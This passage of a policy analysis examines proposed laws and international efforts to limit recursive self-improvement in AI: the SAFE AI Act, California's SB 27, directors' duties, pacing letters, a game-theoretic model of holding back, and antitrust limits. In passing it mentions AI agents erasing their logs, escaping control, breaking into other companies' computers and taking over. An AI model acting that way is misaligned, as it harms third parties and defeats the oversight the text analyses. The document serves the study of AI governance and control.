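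The SAFE AI Act deals with this most directly. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline in November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Jacobs promises civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

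The draft would also let CAISI require developers to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on development inputs, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

Such a bound might take the form

*s*(*t* + 1) − *s*(*t*) ≤ *ρ*

where *s* is a company's best score on an agreed index, *t* is time in years and *ρ* is the permitted annual gain. On the index Anthropic uses, its scores rose 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 points a year afterwards. A limit of 20 would have allowed the old pace and not the new one. However, a company could stay under the limit by testing its best model badly. A limit on inputs such as computing power would be cruder but easier to check.

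| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models | Approval before release | Binding standards and power to block |
| Self-improvement before release | July version required reports on internal use | Approval applies at release | Tests before internal use; possible limits on speed and automation |

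Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after the bill passed, although the emergency power would apply almost at once. If AI progress continued at double its earlier pace, those 18 months would bring what used to be three years of progress. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of the measures would not start until July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for a fully automated researcher.

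### California's proposed speed limit

On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would apply from April 2027 to companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous 12 months and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits in the bill. One caps the share of a company's computing power that can go to frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents. The other bars the company from using a model to automate research for a period after any change to the model's weights, though the company may still train, test or sell it. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

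The delay targets recursion itself. If each successor takes *D* months to train and must then wait *L* months before it can work on the next one, the number of generations in a year is at most

12 / (*L* + *D*)

If training takes one month and the delay lasts three, a company could complete three generations a year instead of twelve. The delay would most restrict models that keep learning during use, because every change to their weights would restart it. It would not apply to an agent that rewrites only its own scaffold, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, though the computing power that agent used would still count toward the computing cap.

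In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses SB 27, though he says that a year ago he would have been too worried about clumsy implementation to do so. He expects strong objections to its main provisions. He is more confident about AB 1, a milder bill introduced the same day, which he thinks would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. A third bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

### What directors already owe their shareholders

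Company directors may already have a legal duty to oversee self-improving AI, even if these bills fail. Most leading American AI companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under the line of cases beginning with *Caremark* in 1996, their directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to serious risks, and must not knowingly ignore warnings. Stanford Law School's post applies this duty to systems that make lasting changes to how they improve, get better at doing so with each cycle, and face little human review.

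The argument relies heavily on *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 case about an ice-cream maker whose products caused fatal listeria infections. Delaware's Supreme Court held that the board needed some system for monitoring food safety, because food safety was central to the business. Controlling a self-improving system is plausibly just as central to an AI company, but no court has said so. Delaware judges have also been reluctant to extend the reasoning to software. They dismissed a similar claim against the directors of SolarWinds after hackers corrupted its software updates, because the shareholders had not shown bad faith.

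Bad faith is the hardest thing for shareholders to prove. A board that chose a weak monitoring system after some thought would probably not be liable. Shareholders would have their strongest case if records showed that directors were told a design would make the system impossible to monitor, then approved it without adequate controls. Senior officers have a similar duty within their own areas, so a chief technology officer who learned that an agent had begun erasing its logs would have to tell the board. The post recommends that management regularly give directors a file on the system's design, logs, approval steps and incident plans.

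This is useful advice, but the duty protects the company more than the public. Shareholders normally sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company, so someone harmed by an escaped agent receives nothing from the suit. Investors who bought shares because AI was speeding up research may not want to sue. Lawsuits also usually come after the damage has happened.

### Experiments A, B and C under these laws

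Most of these laws treat the university group in A and the start-up in B as if they did not exist.

The gap for B comes from thresholds based on computing power. Training a model takes roughly

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. For a model with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that is 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If the start-up then trained 50 successors in turn on a billion tokens each, it would add only 9 × 10²¹, or a third of one per cent. The total would still be about 37 times too small for California's threshold, however capable the last successor was. EU guidance generally treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original computing power.

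B would also escape rules based on revenue, since a young start-up might have none. The federal draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| Law or proposal | A: university scaffold | B: open-weight successors | C: frontier research |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No, unless the starting model is above the threshold | Yes |
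| EU AI Act | No | Probably not | Partly, if the resulting model is for the EU market |
| Chinese ethics review, if done in China | Possibly | Possibly | Probably |
| Delaware directors' duty | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| SB 27 (bill) | No | No | Yes |

Leaving A out is reasonable, but leaving B out is harder to defend because its weights could spread beyond anyone's control. Lawmakers could cover cases like B without licensing every start-up by requiring an independent test when someone trains a chain of successors with little human review and the latest one passes an agreed level of capability. Someone would still have to find such start-ups, most obviously through the cloud providers that rent them computing power.

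### The case against stronger powers

Critics of regulation worry that large companies will write rules that suit themselves, and they have some evidence. Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill, which would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* (Tom's Hardware). Compliance also costs small firms relatively more. A $5 million licensing process would take 0.5% of a $1 billion research budget but 50% of a $10 million one.

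Exempting small firms largely answers the concern about cost, but it leaves B out. Audits need not be ruinous for the other firms, since Hyperdimensional estimates that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average. The worry about capture also applies to the present system, in which companies write their own frameworks. A coalition that includes ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made that argument in a September letter to the Senate. The coalition asked for government standards, compulsory independent audits, and more examination of models before internal use.

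A better objection is that governments do not know enough. Hyperdimensional doubts that officials could design good standards for frontier AI and thinks bad ones could reduce safety. It favors private bodies that verify companies' claims under federal supervision, though it admits that the industry might capture those too. Its author advises a verification institute and holds a small stake in an AI insurance start-up, so he has an interest in that solution. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a federal testing requirement can be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out.

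That is a good reason to fund CAISI before giving it difficult duties. The task is manageable at the frontier because there are only about five leading laboratories, by the Institute for Security and Technology's count. The institute also thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry. If CAISI had the 184 staff IFP proposes and sent half of them to those laboratories, each laboratory would get about 18, three times as many as METR has at Anthropic. Some powers also need less expertise. An inspector can check whether a company kept its logs, followed its own approval procedure and reported all its internal models without knowing the best way to align a successor.

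The remaining concern is harm to open research. Nobody can recall a published model, so a cautious licensing office might refuse to approve open weights at all, and academics would lose the models they can study most freely. Sudden action against hosted models can hurt academics too. Anthropic's two models were unavailable for 19 days in June, longer than the two-week run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Congress could reduce this harm by exempting small experiments, requiring written reasons for an order to withdraw a model, and letting existing research projects keep supervised access. SB 53 also helps modestly by setting up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but the state has yet to find the money to build it.

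## International limits on the pace of self-improvement

If California enforced the speed limit in SB 27, developers outside its jurisdiction could overtake the companies that complied. Countries face the same problem. IFP estimates that American models are about eight months ahead of Chinese models in capabilities. If the United States paused for longer than that, it could lose its lead, and if Chinese developers doubled their pace during the pause, they could close the gap in four months.

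IFP thinks tighter chip controls and measures to stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models might at best extend the American lead to more than two years. Theft of a model's weights could quickly erase that lead. IFP also estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of capability may be falling at least tenfold each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in two years, and developers in many more countries could afford it.

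Still, if American companies stopped producing better models, Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy and would probably slow down too. A pause of a few months might therefore be less risky than the eight-month figure suggests, but a long one would need China to hold back as well.

### Red lines and open letters

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and others signed a list of red lines. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself, or build new systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance.

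That line is hard to apply because it's unclear what people must approve. If they must approve each change, the Darwin Gödel Machine crossed the line in 2025 and caused little alarm. If they need only approve the start of a run, a company could give approval once and leave its agents to work for a year.

As part of a broader campaign, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) urged governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people backed it, but governments appear to have reached no such agreement as of early December.

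On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison later reported 1,324. Signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI unit and Thinking Machines. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

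*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a post by Mowshowitz, gives a rough count of signers by company: 546 at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and DeepMind (1.9%). SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing. The percentages are based on staff numbers from LinkedIn and include people who do no research, so they are weak evidence of what most researchers think.

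Five state legislators went further on 3 September. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York, Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois, and Scott Wiener of California called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The companies would negotiate the framework together, and third parties would be able to verify it. The legislators want this cooperation to last until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken the race for capability, but they do not explain how to compare the two.

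On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued an appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They included the leaders of Norway, Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. They made three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with compulsory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
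2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The appeal does not mention self-improvement, and its original signers did not include the United States, China, Britain or France.

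AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published three days later, asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". Governments would set a common threshold using the companies' own, and independent bodies would verify it. The statement also calls for an authority with power over internal deployment, auditors who choose what to test and publish freely, and an international response to crises that includes ways to shut systems down. By 28 September, its signers included the researchers Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Steve Omohundro and 22 organisations, among them the Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI.

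A common threshold would be a real advance, but governments would first have to choose between the companies' very different definitions.

### What pacing means

The word "pacing" could cover anything from a modest shift of resources to a full stop. IFP takes it to mean the capacity to limit the speed of automated AI research, and proposes an if-then form:

1. Experts specify in advance which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them.
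2. If research crosses a threshold, companies get incentives to move computing power and staff out of those activities.
3. The companies use these resources to spread existing AI more widely, or to make further automation safer by improving the models or strengthening society's defences.

IFP says that paced research could still be much faster than today's. Suppose a company's software is improving at twice its old pace, and the company then moves half of its research computing elsewhere. In the formula Tadepalli uses, computing has an exponent of 0.45, so the pace would fall only to

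2 × 0.5^0.45 ≈ 1.5

times the old one. If the company also gave up half its research labour, human and AI, the pace would return to 1.

Reallocation may also only delay some of the acceleration, because a company can later spend the money from new applications on research. A company like Anthropic, which presents faster research to investors as an advantage, would need large incentives to reallocate.

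### A halt or immediate limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. Under a draft treaty its researchers published in 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and restricts research that could lead to superintelligence. This ban would cover training a model like the one the start-up in experiment B begins with, which took about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

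MIRI's president, Nate Soares, thinks the employees' letter understates the danger. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares argues that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge was safe, officials would close it at once. He also thinks human security measures would be useless once recursive self-improvement seriously began. Mowshowitz agrees that the letter is deliberately vague, but thinks the vagueness was worth it because it let people with different views sign.

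In *Statement*, Brakel (2026), the Future of Life Institute's policy director, calls on countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have made it safe. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had made the same demand. Brakel also wants governments to invest in verification hardware for a future agreement that includes China and the United States. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), its president, Anthony Aguirre, says Anthropic should stop pursuing recursive self-improvement at once and push for laws that bind its competitors too.

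People may struggle to agree on what "safe" means. In October, Conitzer, a game theorist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined a working group that tried to list the conditions for going ahead. Its members filled a spreadsheet with suggestions ranging from fixing cyber vulnerabilities to making sure an AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they disagreed because they imagined different outcomes. Some expected a stronger version of today's AI, others an AI that acts on its own in the physical world, and others one whose thinking people could not follow at all.

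| Proposal | What it would limit | When |
|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Self-improvement without human approval | Always |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet; it asks for tools to limit speed | If society needs more time |
| Bores and colleagues | Whatever the companies agree | Immediately |
| Heads of state | Nothing specific; states would meet | When models cross capability thresholds |
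| AI Safety Connect | Recursive self-improvement, by a common threshold | Until it is safe |
| Brakel | Use of recursive self-improvement | Immediately, until it is safe |
| MIRI | Large training runs and some research | From the start of the treaty |

Immediate limits could last as long as a halt if there are no agreed conditions for lifting them. Under the employees' approach, by contrast, the tools may not be ready until after the acceleration they are meant to control. Governments could reduce both problems by setting an expiry date on early limits and making renewal depend on named tests.

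### The case for continuing

Jeff Clune, who worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, co-founded the start-up Recursive. Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, accepts that the risks are tremendous but gives three reasons for going on:

1. Superintelligence could cure diseases, create abundance, provide nearly free education and help protect the environment. Clune expects these benefits to outweigh the harm.
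2. Humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should work on it.
3. The same methods can make AI safer. Clune and colleagues have already used some of them to find surprising abilities and failures in frontier models automatically.

The potential benefits of AI are a good argument against a permanent ban. Even with a delay, people would die if AI would otherwise have cured a disease sooner. But a delay would only postpone most of the benefits, while a catastrophe could end them, so whether a delay is worthwhile depends on probabilities that Clune does not give.

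Inevitability is a weaker reason because it depends on the assumption that no agreement can work, and people who act on that assumption make an agreement harder to reach. The third reason has the best evidence, since the ReSI system made models more resistant to attack. However, ReSI used a small, bounded loop, so its success does not justify letting a frontier model design its own successor. Clune also has a financial interest in the answer.

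Other people would continue because they doubt the danger. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September that worries about control were no reason to pause AI, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Anthropic expects slow processes elsewhere to limit the effects of recursive self-improvement, according to its essay on the subject, which Conitzer quotes. For example, more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. This is a good reason to doubt that society will change instantly, but it does little to address the danger from agents that can already break into other companies' computers.

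### What 25 researchers think

*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) summarises interviews with 25 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Princeton, Berkeley and Stanford.

| View | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research is among the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 of 25 |
| Recursive self-improvement would make other risks worse | 18 of 25 |
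| Institutions may adapt too slowly | 17 of 25 |
| Some doubt that improvements would feed on themselves | 16 of 25 |
| The first to succeed could take everything | 6 of 25 |
| Current trends will continue until AI matches human researchers | 12 of 21 |
| Companies will release models capable of AI research to the public | 4 of 20 |

At least 11 people (20 + 16 − 25) must have expressed doubt about runaway feedback and still ranked automation among the worst risks. The most common reason for doubting that an intelligence explosion would come soon was that AI may need a sudden breakthrough, for example in memory, creativity or judgement about which ideas are worth testing.

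The sample is small, and Field finished the interviews before the July accidents and the employees' letter. The interviewees disagreed about red lines, partly because a precise threshold is easier to enforce but fits an uncertain risk less well. They all agreed that governments and the public need to see more of what companies are doing, and that governments need to get better at forecasting AI and building safeguards.

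### When each side should hold back

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Conitzer uses a simple game to test whether the comparison fits.

Two players, which could be companies or countries, each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1. Each process also does expected damage *d* to both players. If both start, the expected damage may double, or it may stay the same, for instance if such processes either always destroy humanity or never do.

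Conitzer works through these two extremes and thinks the truth is probably in between. If *k* is the fraction of *d* that a second process adds, one table covers the whole range:

| Your payoff | The other side starts | The other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You start | 1 − (1 + *k*)*d* | 1 − *d* |
| You hold back | −*d* | 0 |

With *k* = 1 and *d* = 3/4, starting earns you an extra 1/4 whatever the other side does. But if both sides start, each ends up with −1/2, when both could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Other values give different games:

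| Expected damage | Risks add up (*k* = 1) | Risks do not add up (*k* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| *d* below 1/2 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| *d* between 1/2 and 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both start, and both gain |
| *d* above 1 | Each should hold back, whatever the other does | Each should do what the other does |

Conitzer illustrates the bottom-right case with two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if the other did not, but once one does, the house is at risk anyway, so the other may as well light one too. Both would be better off if neither did. Conitzer suggests they might end up lighting candles out of habit, because they had always lit small ones safely. AI developers may similarly be used to pressing ahead.

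In that case, how confident do you need to be that the other side will hold back? If *p* is the probability that it will, holding back is the better choice when

*p* > 1/*d*

If the damage is one and a half times the benefit, a side needs to be more than 67% sure that its rival will hold back before doing the same. If the damage is ten times the benefit, 10% is enough. A side that believes the danger is very large should therefore hold back even when it has little trust in its rival.

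The kind of agreement needed depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement needs penalties because each side gains by cheating. The tenants mainly need reassurance, which verification could provide. When the risks add up and *d* is above 1, the two sides only need to understand the danger.

The two sides may also estimate *d* differently. If one side thinks *d* is 1/4, it will start whatever the other does. A more worried rival may then start too, if it thinks doing so would add little damage. Fear of losing the race has a similar effect. Suppose *d* is 3/2, the risks add up, and a side that holds back while the other starts loses a further 1. Holding back is then no longer always best, and each side should again do what the other does.

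Real developers take many small steps instead of pressing one button, and there are more than two of them. The game still helps correct the claim that competition always forces everyone to continue. It also gives governments a reason to share evidence of danger with rivals, because a rival that raises its estimate of *d* may hold back in its own interest.

### Who could oversee an agreement

In June 2026, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, including slowing frontier development when needed. A week earlier, Anthropic had said that slowing AI development would probably be good if it were possible, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. At the Security Council in September, Amodei asked governments to work out how to verify what models can do and to set common standards for testing, loss of control and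 misuse.

Governments are interested in AI, which came up in 128 of 194 statements at the UN General Assembly, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But the United States, which has the leading AI companies, opposes international control. President Trump told the Assembly that the country rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). China's ambassador warned against exclusive technology blocs and promoted open-source models, which would be hard to limit.

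A watchdog would also take time to build. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, but the treaty that obliges most countries to accept its inspections came into force only in 1970. Countries willing to start without the United States could still agree on incident reports and testing standards. Britain plans to pursue a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027.

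IFP wants the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members all have national AI institutes, to work with China and others on guidelines and verification methods. These institutes already have some of the necessary experts. Other countries matter because American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing abroad. The network could write a common test for successor systems, but institutes such as Britain's AISI cannot compel companies to have their systems tested.

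A channel between the United States and China would involve the governments with the most influence over frontier developers. The two countries held talks on AI risk in May 2024 and later that year agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Formal talks then stopped for two years, according to the newsletter aisafetychina.

After a summit in September 2026, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that earlier talks failed mainly because generalist diplomats ran them, and that both governments still lack institutions with technical capacity and authority over frontier models.

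Proposals differ on how much the US and China should attempt together. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want a modest exchange of technical practices, not an arms-control negotiation. IFP also wants the two governments to draft guidelines on automated AI research and discuss which verification technologies they would use. It notes that American and Chinese companies both signed a set of safety commitments in Seoul in 2024.

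Starting with incident reports seems sensible, because both governments can report accidents without revealing how their best models work. A limit on speed would require far more trust, as well as verification that does not yet exist. The institutes could do the technical work in the meantime, and a wider body could adopt it later.

### Antitrust law

Companies could agree on limits without waiting for governments, but doing so might break the law. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to do less research could qualify. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

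Neither case settles the question for AI. The carmakers were delaying a technology that protected the public, whereas AI companies would be delaying one that might endanger it. But the 1978 ruling suggests that companies could not defend themselves just by arguing that competition is dangerous. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, named antitrust as one of the difficulties of coordinating a slowdown.

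IFP's proposed legal protection is much narrower than a pacing agreement. It would let companies share information about threats, such as attempts to copy their models' abilities. A bill in Congress would give companies a defence in court for sharing this information, but they might have to go through expensive litigation before they could use it. IFP therefore wants judges to dismiss such cases promptly.

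Companies would be safer slowing down individually or lobbying together for a law that binds them all. A state can also generally shield private conduct from federal antitrust law by clearly authorising and actively supervising it. Bores and colleagues did not offer this protection when they asked the laboratories to negotiate, though their legislatures could try to provide it.

Any exemption should be narrow, because established companies could use a pacing agreement to keep out start-ups or raise prices. Lawmakers could require the companies to publish the agreed limits and admit a government observer to the negotiations, and forbid them to discuss prices or customers. They could also set the exemption to expire unless the legislature renews it.
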